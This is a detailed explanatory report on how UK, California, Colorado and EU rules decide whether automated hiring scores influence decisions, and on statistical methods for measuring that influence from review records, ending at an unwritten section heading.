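The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. A hiring score is a form of profiling, so the more a shortlist depends on it, the harder it is for the employer to call the recruiter's involvement meaningful.

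An employer that fails the test faces lighter restrictions than in the EU. It may generally automate significant decisions if it tells the applicant, lets her make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

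The ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection predates the Act but addresses the same question. The ICO expects reviewers to check a recommendation actively instead of applying it routinely, and to weigh it against other factors. The recruiter with one hour for 200 applications has 18 seconds for each, so she could hardly do this for all of them.

### California's three conditions

California's test is part of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. As Taft's *Reminder* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, sets out the definition, a decision counts as human only if the reviewer meets three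 conditions. She must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

All three are necessary, and each needs different evidence. A training file can show that the recruiter understood the scores, and a log of opened files can help to show that she looked at something else. Authority is harder to document. A job description can state it, but records showing that recruiters have departed from the ranking without being penalised would be better evidence that it exists in practice.

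The conditions concern how the person worked, not the result, so the California rules can leave an output that shaped the decision unregulated. A recruiter could read all 200 applications, analyse them alongside the scores and then follow the ranking exactly, and her employer would fall outside the rules even if she would have chosen ten other people without the tool.

A business covered by the rules must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it works, and usually let them opt out. According to Taft, one limited exception to the opt-out is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by involving a human before the decision, which a rejected applicant is likely to prefer, or avoid only the opt-out duty by offering a human appeal afterwards.

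*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the regulations apply only to businesses that the underlying privacy act covers, so they do not affect every employer. It describes the California and Colorado thresholds as vastly different.

### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is known as the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (ADMT Act). It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

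The text the Colorado General Assembly enacted covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The government services and benefits category is narrower than it looks because the state's Department of Law, which the Attorney General heads, has stated that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

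The Colorado Act applies if an output "materially influences" a consequential decision. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the output to be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and to affect the outcome. An output can affect the outcome by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) treats the two requirements as separate conditions, so an employer could dispute either the weight of the output or its effect on the result.

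Colorado's AI law has no general exception for human review, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm alert, points out. The alert adds that an output will usually be more than trivial, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. That is a fair presumption but not always true. For example, an employer might use a ranking only to set the order in which a recruiter reads every application, which could save some time without changing who gets an interview.

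The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This could exempt some outputs that influence decisions. If a tool summarises each application in one paragraph and omits an applicant's licence, a recruiter who reads only the summaries may reject that qualified applicant without any score or ranking. The employer could argue that the tool only summarised. However, a list sorted by predicted fit is a ranking, even if the software supplier calls it a way to organise applications.

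### How the presumption changed between August and November

The Colorado Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards for material influence and invited comments before a hearing on 26 October. Under the first, according to the National Law Review, a factor was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and not merely because other factors mattered more. An employer could rebut a presumption of influence by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the AI output, or never saw it.

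The second standard placed more weight on how independently the person worked. Its factors included whether the decision-maker had authority to reach or change the decision based on her own review and analysis, which is close to California's third condition. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that this standard would make it easier for employers to show that a tool fell outside the Act.

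Both versions contained the same basic presumption. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an output such as a score, rank or recommendation counted as a material influence if it pertained to the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or received information it had screened, and it was consistent with the final outcome.

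After receiving more than sixty comments, the department issued an interim draft on 6 October. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's standard as closer to California's, but with a rebuttable presumption that California does not have. A match between output and decision still matters, because the presumption arises when the two match and the decision-maker has seen the output (Jackson Lewis, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). The draft applied the presumption to a promotion tool even where the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files. It also applied it to a list running from "strongest" to "weakest" without numerical scores.

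The department adopted its final version on 19 November. Staney's recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) quotes Rule 6.2 of that version, under which an output about a person, such as a rank, score or recommendation, is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if it is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists two other routes to material influence: using the output to filter, organise or narrow the information considered, or to make the decision without meaningful human involvement.

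Neither account of the adopted rules lists a match between the decision and the ADMT output as a condition for the presumption. Staney also quotes Rule 6.3, which lets an employer rebut the presumption with evidence that it made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output". This rule makes most sense if the presumption can arise without a match. A mismatch therefore appears to be one kind of evidence against the presumption and no longer prevents it from arising.

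The shortlist with nine of the tool's top ten applicants and the one in 14th place shows the effect. If the employer treats the top ten as the tool's recommendation, 189 of the 190 rejections match the output, because those applicants ranked outside the top ten. The other rejected applicant was in the top ten, so her rejection does not match. If the presumption required a match, it would cover the 189 but not her. Without that requirement, it covers all 190, provided the recruiter reviewed the ranked list before deciding.

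There is a good reason to include a recruiter whose shortlist departs from the ranking, because the ranking may still have influenced her choices. The employer also no longer has to decide which positions in a ranking count as a recommendation to know whether the presumption applies. The drawback is that merely looking at the output now raises the presumption, so the employer has to rebut it even when a recruiter glanced at a score and ignored it.

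### What rebuts the presumption

According to Staney's quotations from Rule 6.3, the rebuttal evidence includes "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" by the person who made the decision. That person must have "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review, and the authority and subject-matter expertise to carry it out.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision. The employer can probably rebut it, but only if the manager can provide evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without considering anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it.

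This means that a missing record counts against the employer. If two managers review candidates equally well but only one keeps notes, the legal results may differ.

A manager can provide the listed evidence without proving that the score had no effect. For example, she may interview two candidates, find them equally good and choose the one with the higher score. She could still show that she reviewed substantial other information, had enough time and was free to disagree. It is unclear whether this rebuttal should succeed, because the score decided between the candidates and the statutory question is whether it affected the outcome. A generous reading of the rebuttal would bring Colorado's test close to California's, while under a strict reading independent review would not be enough on its own.

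Evidence that a recruiter sometimes departed from the tool's output also needs care. Rejected applicants are the most likely to question the process, but a rejection departs from the output only if the tool favoured the applicant. For most low-ranked applicants, the employer would have to cite other decisions in which the recruiter departed from the ranking. Those decisions can show that the recruiter was free to disagree with the tool, but not that she considered this applicant independently. An employer could also produce a few pointless departures to have something to cite, so the reasons for them matter as much as the number.

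The rule on time is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because the timestamps in an approval log may show how little time the recruiter had. A vendor's claim that its software cuts recruiters' reading time by 90% may also make it harder for a customer to prove later that its recruiters did the reading.

### The review owed after a rejection

If an output materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the employer must tell that person within 30 days and explain the tool's role. Under the adopted rules, as Staney summarises them, the person can then request more information, which the employer must provide within 15 days. They can also request human review of the decision. The employer must confirm that request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

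An applicant who learns of the tool on the 30th day and immediately asks for review could still be waiting for an answer 75 days after the decision. By then the employer may have filled the post. The Colorado Department of Law's August text, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required the employer to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible".

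That draft shows in detail what the department had in mind, although the final text may differ. The notice to an applicant would give the principal reasons, her score if the decision relied on one, and the personal data behind it. "Internal standards" would not be specific enough as a reason. In one example, 87 people apply for ten interviews, and the 77 who are not selected receive notices. The draft makes no exception for people whose applications nobody opened, so the applicant in 140th place would learn of her score without first having to suspect that a tool had ranked her.

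The reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision and, whenever feasible, would not be that person's subordinate. The employer would have to train the reviewer and protect her from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. Her response would have to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, not repeat the tool's general logic.

How much of the case the reviewer had to reopen would depend on what had gone wrong. If the applicant suspected a technical fault, she could correct the tool and run the decision again. If the tool had lacked relevant information, she would need to consider that information herself. In a third example, a shop's system refuses someone a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked as intended and that the person's credit score was below the threshold, so she may confirm the refusal without examining the underlying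 evidence.

That example weakens the protection. A tool can work as its designer intended and still apply a poor criterion. If the hiring tool scores experience from another industry low, checking that it did so correctly will not help an applicant with ten years of it. Under the draft, she would do better to explain what the tool left out, but she first needs a clear account of how it ranked her.

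The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The factors in the August draft included the size of the harm, whether it could be reversed, the cost of review, the employer's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. Under the draft, the organisation had to show that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. The adopted rules also specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. For an employer with 190 rejected applicants, that limit may matter more than the quality of any one review.

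### Records and how long to keep them

According to the General Assembly's summary of the bill as it stood when it reached the House, developers and deployers must keep for at least three years the records needed to show compliance. That is six times the EU AI Act's minimum for system logs, and the records should still exist when the applicant learns of the ranking after nine months.

The August draft went further for reviews requested by rejected applicants. The employer would record the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training, the times of the review, and the primary evidence available to her. It would also record whether she had access to information about the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors, and whether she approved, modified or overrode the output, with written reasons. Unlike an override log, these records would cover cases where the reviewer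 agreed with the output as well as those where she disagreed.

It still records what evidence was available to the reviewer, not what she examined. The list also applies to the second review, after a rejection. For the recruiter's original review, the presumption gives the employer a reason to keep a comparable record, because an employer without one will struggle to rebut it. The employer has no such reason if it accepts that the Act applies, sends the notices and never tries to show that its recruiter worked independently.

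### Whether Colorado can enforce the law

As of early December 2026, the Department of Law has adopted the rules, but they are not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion, the department files the opinion and the rules with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. To be final by 1 January, they would need to be published by 12 December.

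The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in the federal district court in Colorado, in *xAI v. Weiser*. It has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act and, if necessary, to amend its complaint. Counted from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, though Moore & Van Allen cautions that xAI may not file the motion. The Act still takes effect on 1 January.

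Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which gives applicants no new right to sue. A company that can correct a violation generally has 60 days to do so after receiving notice. An applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under existing law, but a finding that the tool materially influenced her rejection would not prove that anyone discriminated against her.

### Should independent review take a decision outside the law?

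Business groups argued throughout the process that genuine human review should count for more. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that objective signs of meaningful human involvement should weigh against a finding of material influence. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a tighter threshold and contrasted Colorado's with California's, which applies only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

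The statutory text gives this argument some support, because it requires an output to affect the outcome, and a recruiter can see a score without being affected by it. If she reads every application and reaches her own conclusions, a notice that treats the decision as AI-influenced could mislead the applicant. An employer that owes the same duties whether or not its recruiter reads the applications also has less reason to pay for that work.

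After the October draft, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. He also asked for a published cost estimate and either at least 12 months to comply or staged deadlines. He objected that the department's offer to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind future enforcement decisions and gave businesses no examples. At the October hearing, other industry groups raised the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

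EPIC, a US privacy organisation, instead urged stronger rules in comments submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams also testified at the hearing.

There is a strong case for keeping the burden of proof on employers, because they hold the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot find out how long the recruiter spent on her file, or whether the recruiter had seen her score beforehand. If applicants had to prove that the score influenced the decision, an employer could improve its legal position by keeping no records. A conscientious recruiter can also be influenced by a score without knowing it, so her sincere statement that she decided independently does not prove that she did.

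The adopted rules narrow the dispute because they let independent review take a decision outside the Act if the employer can prove the review happened. That answers much of the objection about incentives, since the employer has something to gain from giving its recruiter time to review the output. The objection about cost remains, because a small firm with a conscientious manager but poor records may have to send notices that a large firm with better software can avoid.

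### The hiring case under three laws

The differences between the tests show when an employer subject to all three laws treats applicants in different ways. The third situation in the table comes from the sample record, in which a recruiter first wanted to interview the applicant and her low rank then led the head of recruitment to check her licence.

| What happened | EU | California | Colorado | Deciding record |
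|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the application; the applicant was rejected on rank | Article 22 probably applies | Rules apply | Act applies | Log of opened applications |
| The recruiter read the application and score together, with enough time and authority, and rejected the applicant | Probably outside Article 22 | Outside the rules | Presumed covered; employer can probably rebut | Evidence of what the recruiter read, for how long, and her authority |
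| The recruiter said "invite"; a low rank prompted a check that led to rejection | Probably outside Article 22 | Outside the rules | Presumed covered; rebuttal doubtful | First view, escalation trigger and reasons |
| The manager rejected a shortlisted applicant after an interview, without seeing her score | Probably outside Article 22 | Outside the rules | Arguably covered, because the ranking narrowed the field; rebuttal likely | How the shortlist was made, and the interview notes |

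The employer might contest the first result by arguing that a human, the recruiter, decided to read only the highest-ranked applications. But she decided only where to stop reading, and nobody considered this applicant's qualifications. California's second condition required her to analyse relevant information as well as the output, and an unopened application is strong evidence that she did not.

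The second result is less secure in the EU than in California because of the SCHUFA judgment. If the employer's figures show that low scores almost always lead to rejection, the applicant could argue that the employer draws strongly on the scores. The employer would answer that its recruiter read each file and usually reached the same conclusion. Logs covering many vacancies could show how often the recruiter's decisions matched the scores. But to show whether the recruiter relied on the scores or merely agreed with them, the employer would need a sample of judgements the recruiter made before seeing them.

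In the third situation, the sample record satisfies all three of California's conditions and also shows that the ranking changed the result. In Colorado, the employer could point to the scan of the licence as substantial independent evidence that someone with authority and enough time had reviewed. The applicant would reply that nobody would have looked at the scan a second time if she had ranked higher. The entry stating that the low score prompted the check does the most to explain the employer's decision, but it is also the best evidence that the score influenced that decision.

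## How influence on a decision can be measured from records

Measuring whether an AI output shaped a decision means comparing two decisions on the same case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) for the decision a person makes when she sees the output and D(0) for the decision she makes when she doesn't. The output influenced the case if

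D(1) ≠ D(0)

An ordinary log records only D(1), the decision made with the AI output. If the recruiter saw the ranking and rejected the applicant in 140th place, D(1) is "reject", and D(0), the decision without the ranking, was never made. Recording more detail about the actual decision will not reveal D(0). An organisation has to estimate it from other cases, or arrange the work so that some record of it exists.

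### Why the agreement rate cannot settle it

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the output, is easy to calculate from a log. Suppose two reviewers each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same tool and override it 100 times. Before seeing each output, both write down the decision they would make without the tool, and neither abandons that decision when the output matches it.

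| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First view differed from the output | 100 | 300 |
| Switched to the output | 0 | 200 |
| Kept the first view (override) | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Switch rate | 0% | 67% |

The tool changed none of A's decisions and 200 of B's. Without the first views, their logs would look the same.

The switch rate here is the share of initial disagreements with the output in which the reviewer then adopted it, as in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes it more loosely as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. B's figure would be 20% on that definition, because she changed 200 of 1,000 decisions. An employer that reports a switch rate should therefore state what it divided by.

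Neither version covers cases in which the reviewer's first view already matched the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from these cases. The output may still have influenced the decision. For example, a recruiter who is inclined to invite an applicant but means to check his licence may skip the check when she sees a high score. Her recorded decision stays the same, although the check might have changed it.

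### Influence and harm are separate questions

Suppose 140 of B's 200 switches corrected an error and 60 introduced one. The tool then gave her a net gain of 80 correct decisions. But it also gave 60 people a wrong decision they would not otherwise have received, and the net gain does not make up for the harm to them. A's tool neither corrected nor introduced any errors.

The net gain leaves out the 100 cases in which B kept her first view. If she was right in 60 of those and the tool was right in 40, her 300 disagreements divide as follows.

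| | B switched | B kept her first view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool was right | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| B's first view was right | 60 | 60 | 120 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for each of the two rows. Relative AI reliance applies when the person's first view was wrong and the advice was correct. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopted the advice, which for B is 140 out of 180, or 78%. Relative self-reliance applies when the first view was correct and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept their first view, which for B is 60 out of 120, or 50%. A reviewer who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

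Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are easy to misread separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. In the group that received no explanation of the answer, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a correct view against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. Someone who switched at random in three disagreements out of ten would have scored about the same, although the paper takes the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

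Many studies use a simpler measure that leaves out the person's judgement before they saw the advice. They count any acceptance of correct advice, and any rejection of wrong advice, as appropriate. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. It credits the tool with decisions that the person would have got right alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. If the files contained enough to settle all 300 of B's disagreements with the AI, this decision-maker would switch to the AI's answer in 180 of them and get all 300 right. One who had to switch 200 times, as B did, could still get 280 right. B got 200. Switching too often therefore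 explains 20 of her 100 errors (reliance loss), and switching in the wrong cases explains the other 80 (discrimination loss). The paper expresses each loss as a share of how much the best combination of human and AI could improve on the better of the two alone. That improvement is 120 decisions for B, so her losses are 17% and 67%. Real files seldom settle every case, so these figures overstate how much any reviewer could improve.

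The distinction affects what an employer should do about B. Telling her to trust the tool less would address the smaller loss, but she would gain more from learning where the tool tends to fail. Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions.

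All these measures require someone to know the right answer. An employer finds out how its new employee performs, but not how the 190 rejected applicants would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The employer can still measure influence, since comparing D(1) with D(0) does not require knowing which decision was correct.

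### Weight of advice

If the reviewer's judgement is a number, she can move part of the way towards the output. Researchers measure the movement as

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a recruiter first gives an applicant 40 out of 100, sees that the tool gave 60 and settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the tool's score, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own score, and 1 means she adopted the tool's.

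The recruiter's first score matters because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer can be close to the model's either because the person made a large revision or because their first answer was already close. If the recruiter had started at 54, the same final score of 55 would give a weight of only 0.17.

The ratio is unreliable when the gap between the recruiter's first score and the tool's is small. If a recruiter starts at 59, sees the tool's 60 and ends on 61, the weight is 2, although she changed her score by only two points. If her first score equals the tool's, the formula divides by zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated these cases as missing (0.67% of the total) and changed weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1 (2.67%). An employer whose recruiters usually score close to the tool would have to discard or adjust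 a much larger share.

Comparisons between teams can also mislead. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave advice less weight when it was very close to their own estimate or far from it. Two teams that treat a tool's advice in the same way could therefore have different average weights because the tool disagrees with them by different amounts. Advice close to their own estimate also made people more confident even when they gave it no weight, so a weight of 0 does not prove that the advice had no effect.

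The average weight a reviewer gives a tool's advice can hide differences between individual cases. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice-taking typically report an average weight of about 0.3. A recruiter could produce that figure by moving her score 30% of the way towards the tool's score every time, or by copying the tool's score for three applicants in ten and ignoring it for the rest. In the second case, the tool alone determined the scores of those three applicants. An employer should check the spread of the weights before relying on the average.

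The formula also assumes a single source of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models people who can consult their own AI as well as their organisation's, and treats their forecast as a weighted sum of their first judgement and both recommendations. If a recruiter asks her own chatbot about an applicant before finalising her score, the simple ratio attributes the whole change to the employer's tool. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose estimating the weights by regression over many judgements. This gives each source its own weight and lets the weights differ between people, but the employer still has to record what each source recommended.

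### Recording a view before the output appears

The most direct way to obtain D(0) is to ask the reviewer for it. The reviewer examines the case and saves a decision, then sees the output and saves a final decision. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used this order and 20 relied on novices, so there is less evidence on how well the method works with professionals who have a queue of cases to get through.

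*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a software tool for evaluating documents, such as grant proposals, against set criteria. Reviewers must complete their own assessment before the AI's results appear. The software then shows both side by side, highlights the differences and links each AI judgement to passages in the document. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning and explain what is wrong with it, and an audit log records what they did. The tool was demonstrated on a simulated peer review of one research paper, so the paper shows that software can collect such records, but not how reviewers behave when they have to supply them. Employers may have a legal reason to collect these records, since Colorado's August draft would have accepted an independent judgement recorded before the output as evidence that the output did not influence the decision.

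The method assumes that the reviewer forms her first view as carefully as she would without the tool. A recruiter who knows that a score is coming may skim the application. Her first views will then be worse than the decisions she would have made alone, so the switch rate will overstate the tool's influence. Once she has chosen "invite", she may also defend that view against a score that would have swayed her if she had seen it first. The switch rate will then understate the tool's influence in ordinary use, when colleagues see the score before deciding. Both problems can arise whether or not deciding first makes people more accurate.

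The other assumption is that the output caused the change, but people also change their minds because they look at a case again. An employer can check this by asking for a second decision in a random sample of cases without showing the output. If recruiters change 3% of their decisions after a second look alone and 20% after a second look with the score, the score accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points.

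### Withholding the output at random

An organisation can also hide the output in randomly chosen cases and compare those decisions with the ones made when the reviewer saw it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula used local policy and risk scores based on arrestees' age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset.

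The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases decided without it and 75.5% of the 948 cases decided with it. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points. Most of the agreement in the second group would therefore have occurred without the recommendation, though someone who had only those cases might conclude that the judge relied heavily on the formula. Comparing overall bail rates would have understated the recommendation's influence. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in the first group and 26% in the second, so the recommendation hardly changed how many people had to pay, though it changed decisions about who did.

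The 5.6-point difference in agreement is a net figure, so the recommendation could have changed more than 5.6% of decisions. For example, the difference would be the same if the recommendation changed the judge's decision to match it in 8% of cases and to differ from it in 2.4%, for a total of 10.4% of decisions changed.

The comparison assumes that chance alone determined which cases came with a recommendation, and that seeing a recommendation in one case did not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. The second assumption can fail, because a judge who sees the formula's recommendations all morning may learn their pattern and follow it in the afternoon without seeing them. The measured influence would then be too small. To study harm, Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that arrestees do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, so the recommendation can affect their later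 behaviour only through her decision.

Withholding the output at random also partly solves the selective labels problem. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it. But because the cases were assigned at random, the proportion of arrestees who would have offended if released without cash bail should be the same in both groups. That unknown proportion cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate whether the output made decisions more or less accurate even though they cannot calculate either error rate. In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

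An employer would need to randomise by vacancy rather than by applicant, because a ranking covers everyone who applied. It would also need many vacancies, which may take time to accumulate. With 200 cases instead of nearly 1,900, the standard error in the bail study would have been about six points, larger than the effect itself. The result would still be an average, however many vacancies the employer had. It could show that the ranking changes one shortlist place in ten, but not whether it changed the outcome for the applicant in 140th place. A first view is weaker evidence about the tool in general, but it provides evidence about the individual case.

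### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Some tools convert a score into a label at a fixed cut-off, and an employer can use the cut-off to study the label's influence without changing how anyone works. Suppose a tool marks applicants who score 70 or more as "recommended". Recruiters invite 30% of those who score 68 or 69 and 50% of those who score 70 or 71. Applicants with such close scores should be almost equally good, so most of the 20-percentage-point jump probably comes from the label. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite earlier research on algorithms that used cut-offs in this way.

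The comparison is valid only if applicants on either side of the cut-off are alike in everything except the label. This condition fails if a recruiter can rescan a favoured CV until it reaches 70, or if applicants know the cut-off and adjust their answers to clear it. Nothing else can change at 70 either. If the software also moves recommended applicants to the first screen, the jump combines the effects of the label and the position, and the employer cannot separate them.

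Even a sound comparison covers only applicants near the cut-off, so it gives no estimate for someone with a score of 41. It can also miss gradual influence. If recruiters ignore the label but respond to every extra point, the invitation rate will rise steadily with the score and show no jump at 70, even though the scores may be determining most of the results.

### Planting known errors

Suppose an employer uses the Dutch data protection authority's "mystery shopping" method to plant 50 errors in AI outputs, and its recruiters catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%, so the employer cannot tell whether its recruiters miss a little over a quarter of wrong outputs or more than half. It would need to plant roughly 370 errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points on each side.

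Researchers use much the same measure when they show people incorrect advice in an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one. The catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the errors are, so these figures are not a standard for recruiters. A score that is 15 points too low because the tool misread two job titles is much harder to spot than a CV attached to the wrong name. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the ones the tool makes, and an employer may not know what those are.

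Reviewers must also be unable to tell when they are being tested. If they learn that planted errors arrive in the first week of the month, the catch rate will only measure how they work that week. The employer also needs to check how often reviewers override correct outputs, because a recruiter who overrides half of all outputs at random will catch about half the planted errors without reading any applications.

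Missing a planted error does not by itself prove influence, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the tool. The employer could give the same 50 cases to comparable recruiters without the tool's outputs. If they decide 45 correctly, while those who saw the wrong outputs decided 30 correctly, the outputs account for about 15 wrong decisions. Someone outside the review also needs a list of the planted errors and the power to hold decisions, so that an error the reviewers miss does not affect a real applicant.

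### What edits to a draft show

When the output is a text, such as a letter refusing a benefit or a summary of an application, the organisation can compare the AI draft with the final version. Software can count the words that stayed the same, or calculate the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other. The comparison shows what changed, but not what the person would have written without a draft.

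A reviewer who changes three words in a 300-word letter may have checked every statement against the file and found only three words to correct, or may have corrected a spelling mistake in the first line and stopped reading. To find out which, someone else has to check a sample of lightly edited letters against the files. If 20 letters in 100 contain an error, she is approving letters with errors, whereas a figure of 2 in 100 suggests that the drafts she receives are probably good, though she may still not be reading them. Planting a wrong date or a false reason in a few drafts is a more direct test of whether she reads them.

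The amount of editing is also a poor guide to its importance. Deleting "not" from "you are not eligible" reverses the decision, while rewriting every sentence in a friendlier tone may leave it unchanged. An organisation would learn more by sorting edits by whether they changed the result, the reasons, the facts or only the style. Comments like those reviewers can add in DOCUEVAL would make the sorting easier because they record why the reviewer objected.

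Comparing the AI draft with the final version does not reveal omissions that the reviewer missed. If a summary leaves out an applicant's licence, the most important fact in the application, and the reviewer never opens the CV, neither version will mention it and the comparison will show no change.

### Gamed first views and shortlists

A first view, recorded before the reviewer sees the tool's score, is useful only if it is her real judgement. If the software hides the score until she saves a first view, she can click "reject" for every applicant, look at the scores and then make her actual decisions. She will appear to switch often where the tool favoured an applicant, and to be completely independent where it did not. If her employer treats switching as a sign of weak review, she has a reason to guess what the tool will recommend and enter that instead. Her switch rate then falls towards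 zero while the tool's influence stays as strong as before. First views that take two seconds, or that are all the same, can reveal the most obvious cases. Comparing her first views with her decisions in cases where the employer withheld the score altogether would be a better test.

An honest first view can also carry the tool's influence. A recruiter who has seen its rankings for two years may have come to favour applicants from large firms because it ranks them highly. Her first views will match the output more and more often, and her switch rate will fall, because the tool has already changed how she judges people. To detect this, the employer would need judgements from before it introduced the tool, or from recruiters who have never used it.

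The manager in the hiring case can record her own view of each interviewee before seeing any score, but by then the ranking has already narrowed the field to a shortlist. The switch rate at the interview stage can be zero even if the ranking decided who got an interview, so the employer has to measure influence at the shortlisting stage.

The sample record shows one way to measure the ranking's influence. The recruiter read a random 20 of the 170 applications ranked below 30th, with the scores hidden. If her first view was "invite" for two of them, the best estimate is that she would have wanted to invite 17 of the 170. The sample is small, so the 95% range is wide, from about 5 to 51. Some of those applicants would have missed out even without the ranking, because there were only ten interview places and other applicants were stronger. To find out how many lost an interview because of the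 ranking, the employer would have to decide what the recruiter would have done without the tool, then have someone draw up a shortlist that way from the same 200 applications.

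## Controlled experiments on people reviewing AI outputs

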